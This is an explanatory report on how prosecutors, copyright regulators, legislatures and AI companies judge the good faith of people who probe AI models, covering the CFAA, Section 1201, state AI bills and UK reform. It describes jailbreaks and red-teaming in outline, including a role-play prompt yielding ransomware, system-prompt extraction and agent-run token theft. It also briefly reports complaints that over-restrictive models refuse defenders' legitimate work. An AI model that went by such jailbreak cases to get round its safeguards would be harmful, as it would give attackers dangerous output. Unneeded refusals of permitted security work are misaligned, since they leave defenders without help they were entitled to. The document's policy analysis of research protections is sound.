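# How institutions judge the good faith of people who probe powerful AI

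## Why honest intent has to be judged by outward signs

A good-faith test is a rule that grants protection or access to people an authority judges to be acting honestly and for an accepted purpose. Prosecutors apply such tests to security researchers who enter other people's computers to look for flaws. Courts apply them to journalists who refuse to name a source. AI companies have begun to apply them to outsiders who probe their models, which means deliberately testing them for flaws or unwanted behavior. Because none of these authorities can observe intent, they rely on criteria, which are outward signs of intent such as registration with an official body or prompt reporting of a flaw.

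Suppose two people discover a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, and each uses it to obtain instructions for making a toxin. One sends the transcript to the company that built the model, while the other keeps it and starts buying ingredients. Until the model answers, both have done the same thing, and the company's logs hold the same text for both.

Intent is even harder to judge in real cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes five cases in which biologists sought help that could have served medicine or a weapon. One involved a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, which could lead to a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases, but wrote of the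 scientists that it does "not assert that they intended harm." Much of its suspicion came from evidence outside the biology. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, users had routed their traffic through American servers to get around regional blocks, and one researcher told Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet program that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so asking them what they intended might not have revealed the program's purpose, even if they had answered truthfully.

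*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, makes the case against forbidding outsiders to probe AI models, although a ban would spare companies from having to judge outsiders' intent. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or contracts. They also differ in background and discipline from developers, who often have little in common with the people AI harms most. And they have no commercial tie to the company whose product they judge.

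That last advantage is easy to overstate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says independence depends on who controls model access, computing power, funding and the right to publish, as well as who the evaluator is. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new fraud and phishing tasks, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform and Kenya did not set the scoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that legal risk also gives evaluators an incentive to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It suggests writing a safe harbor into the evaluation agreement. A safe harbor is a promise or rule against punishing conduct that meets stated conditions, and here it would cover only work within the agreed scope.

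### What good faith means in law

American commercial law has two definitions of good faith, and the difference matters to anyone judging a tester. The older one, "honesty in fact," concerns only the person's state of mind. ALI and NCCUSL's *Official Comments to Article 1*, the commentary by the two bodies behind the Uniform Commercial Code, describes how a stricter definition replaced it. At first, only merchants selling goods also had to observe "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing." Successive amendments extended that duty to other parties and to nearly every part of the code. The comments add that fair dealing concerns how fairly a person acts, not how carefully. By that distinction, a tester who crashes a server by accident has failed in care, while one who demands money before describing the flaw has failed in fairness.

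The stricter version is attractive partly because a breach of it is easier to prove. CALI's *Good Faith*, a text for law students, notes that subjective dishonesty is hard to prove without documents, whereas a borrower can call a banker to testify that a reasonable banker would have extended the loan. The Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law which Feinman quotes, also relies on shared standards, defining good faith partly by excluding conduct that violates "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness." Such standards work best where a trade has settled habits. Bommasani and colleagues call the models behind today's AI products "an immature technology with immature norms," so a judge looking for the community standard on jailbreaking may not find one.

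The U.S. Supreme Court set out the practical case against examining motives in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a suit against two White House aides over the dismissal of an Air Force employee. At the time, officials sued for damages could defend themselves by showing good faith, which depended partly on their state of mind. Because some courts treated sincerity as a question for a jury, judges could rarely dismiss weak cases before trial. Lawyers could question an official's colleagues at length, and there was often no clear limit to the relevant evidence. The Court therefore shielded officials unless their conduct violated clearly established rights "of which a reasonable person would have known."

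It is disputed how completely *Harlow* removed an officer's state of mind from qualified immunity. Preis (2025), in *Qualified Immunity & Subjective Knowledge*, notes that courts still deny immunity to officers who "knowingly violate the law" and then, almost immediately, declare an officer's knowledge irrelevant. He traces both positions to *Harlow*. The ruling is good evidence that inquiries into motive are burdensome, but weaker evidence that a legal system can do without them.

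### Four kinds of test

Good-faith tests differ in which outward facts they turn on.

| Kind of test | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status test | Who the person is: employer, accreditation, nationality, profession | A company opens a restricted model only to staff of registered laboratories. |
| Conduct test | What the person did: data taken, harm avoided, flaw reported | A researcher keeps her protection if she copied no customer records and reported the flaw. |
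| Purpose test | What the person was trying to achieve | A researcher keeps her protection only if she entered the system to find flaws. |
| Belief test | Whether the person had reasonable grounds to think a claim true, whatever the motive | An engineer who reports a hidden danger keeps his job even if he did it to spite his manager. |

Actual rules usually combine tests of purpose and conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes instructions given to federal prosecutors in 2022. They are not to charge a researcher who accessed a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, and who worked in a manner "designed to avoid any harm." The first condition tests purpose and the second tests conduct. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the computer's owner does not qualify by calling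 it research. The word "solely" seems to require a judgment about motive, but a prosecutor will normally have to infer motive from conduct, and a ransom demand is among the clearest evidence of it.

Rules of this sort can be compared by who qualifies, what testers must do, who decides and when, and what testers are protected from. An authority that decides in advance gives the tester certainty, but it has no conduct to inspect yet, so it tends to rely on the tester's status. A prosecutor who decides afterwards can look at what the tester did, but by then the tester has already taken the risk. The choice of judge also matters. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes that AI companies promise not to punish honest researchers, objects to letting the companies alone decide who acted in good faith.

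A tester may want protection from prosecution, a civil suit, an account ban, dismissal or a court order to reveal sources. Different people hold these powers. The Justice Department's policy, for example, restrains federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

### Impostors, honest people and the cost of a sign

A rule that judges good faith by outward signs can admit an impostor or refuse an honest tester. Anthropic's report gives an example of the first error involving bug bounties, which are programs that invite outsiders to report flaws and pay for valid reports. An attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had infiltrated and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker met the programs' main criterion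 by reporting real flaws.

Treating honest people as suspect also does harm. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders responding to an attack, while their adversaries face no such limits.

With a given set of criteria, applying them more strictly stops more malicious users but also turns away more honest ones. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported for *The New York Times* that Anthropic could not tell whether the biologists' research was legitimate and chose caution because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences. That reasoning is sound for pandemic viruses but much weaker for someone testing whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants. Refusals also do harm that is hard to see, because a flaw that nobody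 was allowed to look for leaves no record. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a ban based on affiliation alone would have blocked mainly harmless work.

A criterion separates honest testers from impostors only if it is worth meeting for honest testers but not for impostors. The burden of meeting it, relative to the benefit of passing, must therefore be greater for impostors. If both groups find the criterion worth meeting, everyone meets it and the authority can't tell them apart. If neither does, the criterion keeps out the honest testers it was meant to admit, along with the impostors. A uniform fee is a poor criterion because a hobbyist may give up at an amount that a state intelligence service would not notice.

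Prompt reporting is, at least in principle, a better sign of good faith than a bare declaration of good purpose, which anyone can easily make. An honest researcher loses little by reporting a flaw promptly, because she meant to report it anyway, while a thief would lose the chance to exploit it. But the report has to come before the flaw can be exploited. An attacker who has already copied the data gives up very little by reporting the flaw afterwards, and may collect a bounty for it.

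Outward signs can distinguish honest intent from a sham only if the sham cannot share them, as in commercial law. Lenders sometimes disguise a secured loan as a lease, and American courts used to infer the parties' intent from clues such as whether the supposed lessor had storage facilities. ALI and NCCUSL explain that most of these clues were equally consistent with genuine leases. The drafters replaced the test of intent with economic tests, such as whether the lessee could end up owning the goods for a nominal sum.

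AI makes good faith harder to judge because it makes it easier to look serious. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat technical sophistication as a reliable clue to who is behind an operation, because lone individuals can now run campaigns that once required skilled teams. In one of the biology cases, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application, with hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, in about an hour. Paperwork requirements have probably lost much of whatever power they had to deter impostors.

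### How probing a model differs from breaking into a computer

Proposals for protecting AI testers borrow heavily from computer security, where researchers and companies have had much longer to work out rules. Those rules are a useful model for AI testing, but they don't fit it perfectly.

Someone probing a model often just types into her own account, breaching the terms of service without getting past any technical barrier. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing contrary to those terms could by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. The Justice Department's 2022 policy makes federal charges on that basis unlikely, since violating an access restriction in the terms is no longer sufficient on its own. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concluded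 that the statute also offers companies limited recourse. It found that no model maker had yet sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms, and that companies had only suspended accounts. For many testers, then, the most immediate threat is a ban, which the company whose product they are criticizing can impose without going to court.

A conventional vulnerability usually sits in code that the vendor can rewrite, whereas a jailbreak exposes a behavior that may have no patch. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email whose text is identical to that of a benign one, so no filter can block the first and permit the second. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its toxin cases. Because it cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, it holds that a classifier, a program that screens requests, "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

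This complicates coordinated disclosure, one of the best-established signs of good faith in security. A researcher who follows it reports a flaw privately first, then publishes on a timetable agreed with, or announced to, those who can fix it. If no fix is coming, it is unclear what the researcher is waiting for. It may also be unclear whom to tell. Jailbreaks written for one model often work on others, so Bommasani and colleagues call for a way to route reports to every affected party, not just the developer whose model the researcher tested.

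A security researcher can often prove that a system has a flaw by reading a single harmless file, but a tester who wants to show that a model gives accurate help with a pathogen may need to obtain that help. She can practice harm minimization, which means doing no more than is needed to show that a flaw exists and taking or damaging nothing else, and still end up with dangerous material. Publishing it would spread the danger, but withholding it makes her claim harder to check. Anthropic withheld the specific agents and techniques in its own biology cases, so readers have to take much of its assessment on trust.

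Finally, an AI agent may carry out the test on a person's behalf. In one of the thefts that Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all of the work, collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Honest researchers use agents too. Their conduct is harder to judge when they do, because a person who chose the target and told the agent to be careful may not have chosen the step that copied too much data. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy project Disclose.io, reports that none of ten state bills on frontier AI contains a safe harbor for security research done with a model's help. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model." It imposes no duty on researchers, but it gives those developers a reason to block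 requests that resemble an attack, as honest researchers' requests often do.

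## US exemptions for security researchers and how far they reach AI

Two federal statutes can make an American security researcher liable even if she steals nothing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes entering computers without permission, and section 1201 of the copyright act forbids breaking the digital locks on software. Officials have made exceptions for honest researchers under both, using almost the same definition of good faith. They wrote that definition for people looking for bugs in code, and it fits some kinds of AI testing much better than others.

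### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 in response to the hacker film *WarGames*, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally entering a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access." It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and anyone who suffers significant damage or loss can also sue. Prosecutors long argued that people exceeded their authorized access if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden reason, so breaching a website's terms could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money.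 The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by reaching files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, whatever his motive.

The Court left open whether a written rule can by itself put part of a computer off limits, or whether the owner must also put up a technical barrier. The Justice Department reserves the right to charge someone who violates a contract that forbids all access to particular files or accounts, rather than access for particular purposes. Crowell & Moring doubts that this exception is consistent with *Van Buren*. The exception could matter to AI testers, who can sometimes get a chatbot to output the hidden instructions its company gave it. If the terms of service forbade all access to those instructions, a prosecutor might try to treat the output as access to a forbidden file, though the argument looks weak when the company's own product supplied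 the text.

### What the 2022 charging policy requires

The Justice Department's policy goes further than *Van Buren* because it can spare a researcher prosecution even if she entered a forbidden part of a computer. Its three conditions concern the purpose of the access, how the researcher carried it out and how she used what she learned.

The researcher must have accessed the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability. "Solely" is more workable if it means that she had no purpose at odds with getting the flaw fixed. Read literally, it would exclude almost every professional, since researchers also hope for bounties, publications and jobs. Prosecutors can hardly intend that when companies openly pay for such work. The words "security flaw or vulnerability" are probably the bigger obstacle for people who test AI. A prompt that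 makes a company's chatbot hand over customer records plainly exposes a security flaw, but it's much less clear that a model has one if it rates job applicants with foreign names lower than others.

The researcher must also have worked in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public." Because this condition concerns how the work was designed and not only its outcome, a researcher who took sensible precautions and still caused an outage has a good argument that she met it. Her argument would be weak if she foresaw even a small harm to users and went ahead anyway, because the condition covers "any harm." The condition does not mention harm to the company's reputation, which is often the company's main concern.

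Finally, she must have used the information "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. "Primarily" is looser than "solely," so a researcher can earn a speaking fee from her findings. Because the condition covers a whole class of services, she can also publish a flaw in one chatbot to warn people who use others. She would fail the condition if she sold the flaw to someone who planned to exploit it. The weakness of this condition is that nobody can know at the moment of access, when she most needs certainty, whether she will meet it.

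The policy doesn't restrict who can qualify, so a teenager with no degree or employer is eligible on the same terms as a professor. It also doesn't require researchers to report the flaw to the company or wait before publishing, although a prompt report would be good evidence that they met all three conditions.

Prosecutors still consider intent. According to Crowell & Moring, they should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. If the evidence is ambiguous, the researcher gets no presumption in her favor, so she has reason to keep a test plan and dated notes. An impostor can write those too, but an email that reached the company before anyone there had noticed the intrusion is harder to fake.

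### Extortion presented as research

The U.S. Department of Justice's policy gives one example of bad faith, extortion. The department advises prosecutors to consult its computer crime section about applying this part of the policy, which suggests that the department expected difficult cases.

Crowell & Moring describe a difficult case from cryptocurrency. People who find a flaw in the code that controls digital assets sometimes prove it by transferring the assets to themselves. Some call themselves ethical hackers and demand a bounty before returning the assets. The transfer alone is ambiguous, since it may keep the assets from a thief. The firm did not predict how prosecutors would treat such conduct. But a person who withholds someone else's property until paid is using the flaw as leverage, which is hard to reconcile with access "solely" for testing. Asking for a reward after returning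 the assets is different, because the owner is free to refuse.

Being paid through an official bounty program doesn't protect an extortionist. Uber paid two hackers through its program in 2016, and they later pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy. An AI company could face the same situation if someone copied private conversations and offered to delete them for a fee. That person would fall outside the policy even if the technical finding were real and valuable.

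### Who can still act against a researcher

The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and Crowell & Moring point out that it does not change the CFAA or create new rights. A defendant cannot have charges dismissed just because a prosecutor misjudged her good faith. Prosecutors may also see the facts differently than a well-intentioned researcher does.

The researcher's main safeguard is a set of internal checks at the U.S. Department of Justice. All federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring any charge under the act. If the section recommends against charging, they must inform the deputy attorney general before going ahead, and in some cases need the deputy's approval. This means specialists review the case, which helps because the local prosecutor may never have handled a hacking case. The checks do protect the researcher, but she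 takes no part in them and cannot appeal.

The policy does not bind civil plaintiffs or state prosecutors, who enforce their states' own computer crime laws. A company can sue over conduct that the department decided not to prosecute, and even a weak suit can be expensive to defend.

The department can also withdraw the policy as easily as it adopted it in 2022, when it replaced guidance from 2014 with immediate effect and without a vote in Congress. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration might interpret the same test differently and charge a researcher who had relied on the policy. She could argue that it was unfair to prosecute her after telling her she was safe, but only once she had been charged.

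It is hard to tell how many prosecutions the policy has prevented. When Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced it, she said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research, which implies that the policy changed little in practice. Crowell & Moring suggest that prosecutors might now treat Aaron Swartz's case differently. Prosecutors charged Swartz, an internet activist, in 2011 with downloading academic articles in bulk, and he killed himself in 2013 while the case was pending. But he was collecting articles, not looking for a flaw, so the definition of security research would not have helped him. A separate part of the policy, on people who merely break a website's rules, might have.

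That part lists conduct that is not enough by itself for a federal charge, including using a pseudonym on a site that prohibits it and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. Researchers use fictional applicants to find out whether such sites discriminate, and they can test an AI hiring tool in the same way. This protection doesn't depend on the researchers' good faith.

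### The policy applied to two invented cases

Suppose a tester pays for an ordinary chatbot subscription and writes a role-play prompt that gets the model to produce working ransomware. The company's terms forbid any attempt to bypass its safeguards. She saves the output on a computer with no internet connection, doesn't run it, and sends the company her prompt the next day.

She probably never needs the research exception, because she used her own account, reached no one else's data, and a breach of the terms is not enough for a federal charge. If a prosecutor looked at her conduct, she would have a strong case that she met all three conditions. Her purpose was to test a safeguard against criminal use, which is close enough to a security flaw, and she contained the output and reported the prompt. Her case would be weaker if she had posted the working prompt to a forum where people trade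 malware, even if she called the post research. A malicious user who typed the same prompt would also escape a charge based on the terms of service alone, though using the ransomware would be a serious crime.

Her position is worse if the company closes her account and sends a letter forbidding her to return, and she then opens a new account under another name. The policy treats a pseudonym as harmless by itself, but it directs prosecutors toward people who are "not authorized at all" to access a computer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a written demand to stop. A tester who ignores such a letter therefore takes a real risk, and the company whose model she is criticizing decides whether to send one.

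In the other case, a user notices that the web address of her saved conversation ends in a number. She changes one digit and sees a stranger's conversation with the chatbot. The exemption for people who merely break a website's rules offers her little help. The Justice Department's example of conduct that deserves its attention is someone with one email account who knowingly reads other users' emails.

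Her first look may have been an accident, and the CFAA covers only intentional access. After that she needs the research exception, and whether it covers her depends on what she does next. She could open a second account of her own, put a harmless sentence in it and check whether the first account can read it. That would prove the flaw without exposing anybody. If she instead wrote a script to download 10,000 conversations to show how large the problem was, she would have trouble claiming that she had designed the work to avoid harm. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and copying those conversations is an intrusion even if she deletes them afterwards.

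The policy works well in this case because the flaw is conventional. The tester can prove it with her own data, the company can repair it, and each step toward harm leaves a record. A prosecutor has fewer such signs to go on with a jailbreak, since the dangerous output may be the only proof that the jailbreak works.

### Section 1201 and its exemption for security research

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to discourage the piracy of films, music and software. It prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Since copyright protects software, the prohibition also covers the locks on the code in cars, voting machines and medical implants. A copyright owner can sue for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the researcher copied nothing for sale.

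The permanent exemption that Congress included for encryption research relies on quite different signs of good faith from the Justice Department's. Courts must consider the researcher's status, meaning whether she is employed, trained or studying in the field, and whether and when she told the copyright owner what she had found. Another permanent exemption, for security testing, requires the permission of the computer's owner or operator, so an outsider whom the owner doesn't want can't use it.

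For everything else, researchers depend on temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which to adopt, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the prohibition is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or is likely to within three years. The first proceeding, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In the ninth, the Register recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

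The exemption for good-faith security research dates from 2015 and originally had heavy restrictions. Rules published in the Federal Register in 2018 and 2021 removed most of them.

| Condition | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers could test | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and medical implants not in use for patient care | Any lawfully acquired device, plus computers and networks whose owner or operator authorized the work | No change |
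| When they could start | After 12 months, except for voting machines | At once | No change |
| Where they could work | In a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm | In any environment designed to avoid harm | No change |
| Effect of breaking another law | Loss of the exemption | Loss of the exemption | The exemption survives, but gives no defense under the other law |

Until the 2021 change, a researcher who violated any other law, including the CFAA, also lost her protection under copyright law. One dispute about authorization could therefore expose her to two federal claims.

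The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Register's 2021 text and widened it to include online services. The bug bounty company HackerOne has since reused that definition in a safe harbor for AI research. But the copyright exemption still applies only to devices the researcher lawfully acquired and to systems whose owner or operator has agreed. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on her own laptop can meet that condition, but she needs the developer's permission to break a lock on a model on the developer's servers.

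The exemption also covers only the act of breaking a lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Librarian has no authority to create exceptions to the separate bans on trafficking in circumvention tools. A researcher may therefore break a lock lawfully but face legal risk if she gives others a program that does the same, which makes her work harder for them to repeat.

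The exemption has not stopped companies from making threats. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who helped obtain the original exemption in 2015, report that within the past three years copyright holders have threatened one of them with litigation over his research on voting systems. They also report that software makers have threatened journalists who cover security research. The petition doesn't name the companies, and Blaze and Bellovin have an interest in showing that they still need the exemption, but it includes a declaration under penalty of perjury. It also describes work that the exemption has made safer, including the DEF CON Voting Village, an annual event at a hacker convention where participants have found ways to exploit flaws in voting machines then in use in American elections.

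### The refusal of an exemption for AI research

In the proceeding that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for their own exemption. The request began as a petition about studying bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported a broader exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including discrimination and other harmful output as well as security. They needed a new exemption because the existing one covers only research on a "security flaw or vulnerability."

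The law requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. NTIA favored an exemption. Earlier in 2024 it had called for independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems, and legal threats against outside testers would undermine that goal. But its advice doesn't bind the Register. Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

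Perlmutter's reason was that an exemption would not solve the testers' problems. An exemption can only remove liability under section 1201, so applicants have to show that this section is what stands in their way. The testers mostly complained that AI companies' terms of service restrict testing and that the companies suspend the accounts of people who break them. A company can do both without copyright law because it controls the servers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said that the Office had examined each alleged harm and found that an exemption would not relieve it.

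Perlmutter also thought that several common techniques probably did not violate section 1201 in the first place. They included writing prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. The prohibition concerns access to copyrighted works, and a jailbreak changes what the model writes without decrypting the model's code or giving the tester a copy of it.

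This guidance was in some ways more useful to testers than a narrow exemption for jailbreaking would have been, because an exemption might have implied that jailbreaking was otherwise illegal. But the Register's view does not bind a court in a private lawsuit, and it concerns only copyright. Opening a new account after a ban may be lawful under section 1201 and still lead to a claim under the CFAA if the company has told the tester to stay away.

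Her reasoning is strongest for models that people reach through a website or an app, and less convincing for encrypted models that manufacturers ship inside products such as phones, cars or toys. A researcher who studies one of these products owns the device, and no company can shut them out by closing an account, so the encryption and the law that protects it may be the real obstacles. The existing exemption covers a researcher looking for a security flaw, but may not cover one testing whether a toy gives children dangerous advice. That gap was small in 2024, but it will grow as more products carry their own models.

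The U.S. Copyright Office stressed that a refusal is "not based on a policy determination" about the merits of the activity. It also stressed that applicants can apply again in the next proceeding with more evidence. Wilson suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

### The proceeding now under way

The next chance to request exemptions opened in June 2026, with petitions due by August 24. On October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and sorted the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of those classes until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. Exemptions from this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

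The exemption for security research looks safe. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investor newsletter, lists it among those the Office intends to renew by a streamlined procedure. Under that procedure, petitioners need only submit a brief explanation and a sworn declaration, unless an opponent produces evidence that the original case for the exemption no longer holds. The Office denied the streamlined procedure to only one exemption, for repairing medical devices, after manufacturers and entertainment trade groups objected. Even an established exemption can therefore be contested again every three years.

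The proceeding covers AI research less clearly. Gayed names captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair among the ten classes, and none of those would help someone who tests a model for bias. The Office did address AI under an older exemption, which lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks on books and films to analyze them in bulk. It agreed that they may do this to compile data for training AI models, so for now university researchers have clearer permission to break locks for that purpose than to test whether someone else's model is trustworthy.

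Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need better evidence than the applicants had in 2024. A complaint about suspended accounts will probably fail again. A stronger application would identify specific products whose digital locks block researchers' access to the model, and show that fear of section 1201 stopped a planned study.

### State laws on frontier AI

State legislatures could have filled some of these gaps, since several have passed laws on powerful AI models. Disclose.io examined ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, and none contains a safe harbor for researchers. Four have become law, one each in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The ten bills require large developers to publish safety frameworks, plan for catastrophic risks or report incidents, and none creates any liability for researchers.

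Disclose.io's main concern is that the bills will lead developers to refuse more requests from people who use a model to test some other system. It accepts that these laws deal with disasters and that no ordinary security test comes near the Michigan bill's threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it argues that a developer will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to a disaster, long before anyone uses it for one. The group presents this as an inference. It also acknowledges that the bills did not cause today's refusals, because AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

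The bills differ in how much a model must do on its own. Michigan's covers any help from a model, so it could apply to a researcher who asks a chatbot to interpret a scan. California's law and several others refer to models that act without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes a researcher who directs the work herself, but it could include an automated scanner that a client has hired her to run.

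Connecticut comes closest to recognizing honest research. Its law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also damages data or disrupts a system, so a test with the owner's consent is not a cyberattack. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends this wording to other states but notes that it doesn't forbid a developer from treating an authorized test as misuse. Like the permanent exemption for security testing that Congress wrote in 1998, the definition depends on the owner's consent, so it doesn't protect a researcher who probes an AI company's systems without permission.

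## Accreditation in Britain, rules of conduct in Belgium and Portugal

Under British law, the legality of testing a system also depends on the owner's consent, and there is no exemption for honest security research. The government has promised to add one, but people briefed on its plans say it would depend on professional status, and only a few hundred accredited professionals could qualify. Belgium and Portugal protect researchers of any background who follow set rules on testing and reporting.

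### An offense that ignores motive

Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to secure computer material against "unauthorised access or modification." Under section 1, a person commits an offense if she makes a computer perform any function intending to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that she knew this and intended to gain access, but they don't have to prove why she wanted it or that she succeeded.

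In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal through its website. He had begun to suspect that the site was fake and altered its web address to test it. The judge expressed regret but fined him, because a good reason for testing was no defense.

Others have come close to arrest. Simon Whittaker, head of cybersecurity at the consultancy Instil, told Computer Weekly that police almost broke down his front door over a mistaken link between his work and the WannaCry ransomware attack. Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act* (2025) also cites a 2020 finding that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. The finding comes from the CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of parliamentarians, academics and industry bodies that wants the act changed, and it doesn't show how many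 professionals were prosecuted.

For now, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who entered a criminal's network during an investigation and raised the matter with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. That may well have been true, but a company can't use a police officer's reassurance to satisfy an insurer.

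### The promised defense

In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected an amendment that would have protected researchers who could show that they had acted in the public interest. He argued that it could create a loophole for criminals. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was now considering a "statutory defence" that researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities" could raise in court. They would have to meet "certain safeguards," which he did not list.

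Ministers gave a few more details on February 24, 2026, when a parliamentary committee debated two amendments to a separate bill on cybersecurity. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records the technology minister Kanishka Narayan saying that the Home Office was developing a "limited defence" to section 1. He said it would have to apply across the economy, because restricting it to essential services would be impractical.

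A defense to section 1 alone would leave researchers exposed under other parts of the act. Section 3, for example, covers people who impair a computer's operation through an unauthorized act, even if they were only reckless. A researcher whose test crashed a server could have a complete defense to unauthorized access and still be charged under section 3.

One of the amendments, from the Conservative opposition, offered a different way to identify honest researchers. It defined "ethical vulnerability research" as access intended to find weaknesses and make the system more resilient. Researchers would have had to keep their findings secure and share them only with the people responsible for the system. This test of purpose and conduct was open to anyone, but read literally, it would have prevented researchers from ever publishing, even after the owner had fixed the problem or refused to.

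Narayan declined to give a technical definition of ethical vulnerability research, but described it as trying to find vulnerabilities through simulated attacks. The plans that leaked three months later would not protect such attacks.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative program, placed the reform in the National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that there was no draft text, and that Labour had proposed a public-interest defense while in opposition. The briefing papers also proposed "Cyber Crime Risk Orders," which could restrict people the authorities consider an ongoing cyber threat.

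The reform was still pending in July, when CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming" after a House of Lords debate on the separate cybersecurity bill. In that debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the Earl of Effingham complained that the cybersecurity bill did nothing about the Computer Misuse Act. UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) tracks a similarly named law that went through Parliament that summer. It is evidently a different measure, because the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments to it by July 6, before the campaign called the promised bill forthcoming. The known terms of the defense therefore come from people the government briefed in May, and the bill's wording will override them.

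### Who would qualify, and for what

According to The Record, the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, which means sending them requests to learn what software they run and whether it has known weaknesses. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside Britain. A scan might reveal that a company had left a server running an AI model open to the public, but not that a certain prompt makes the model disclose private data, because finding that out requires conversing with the model.

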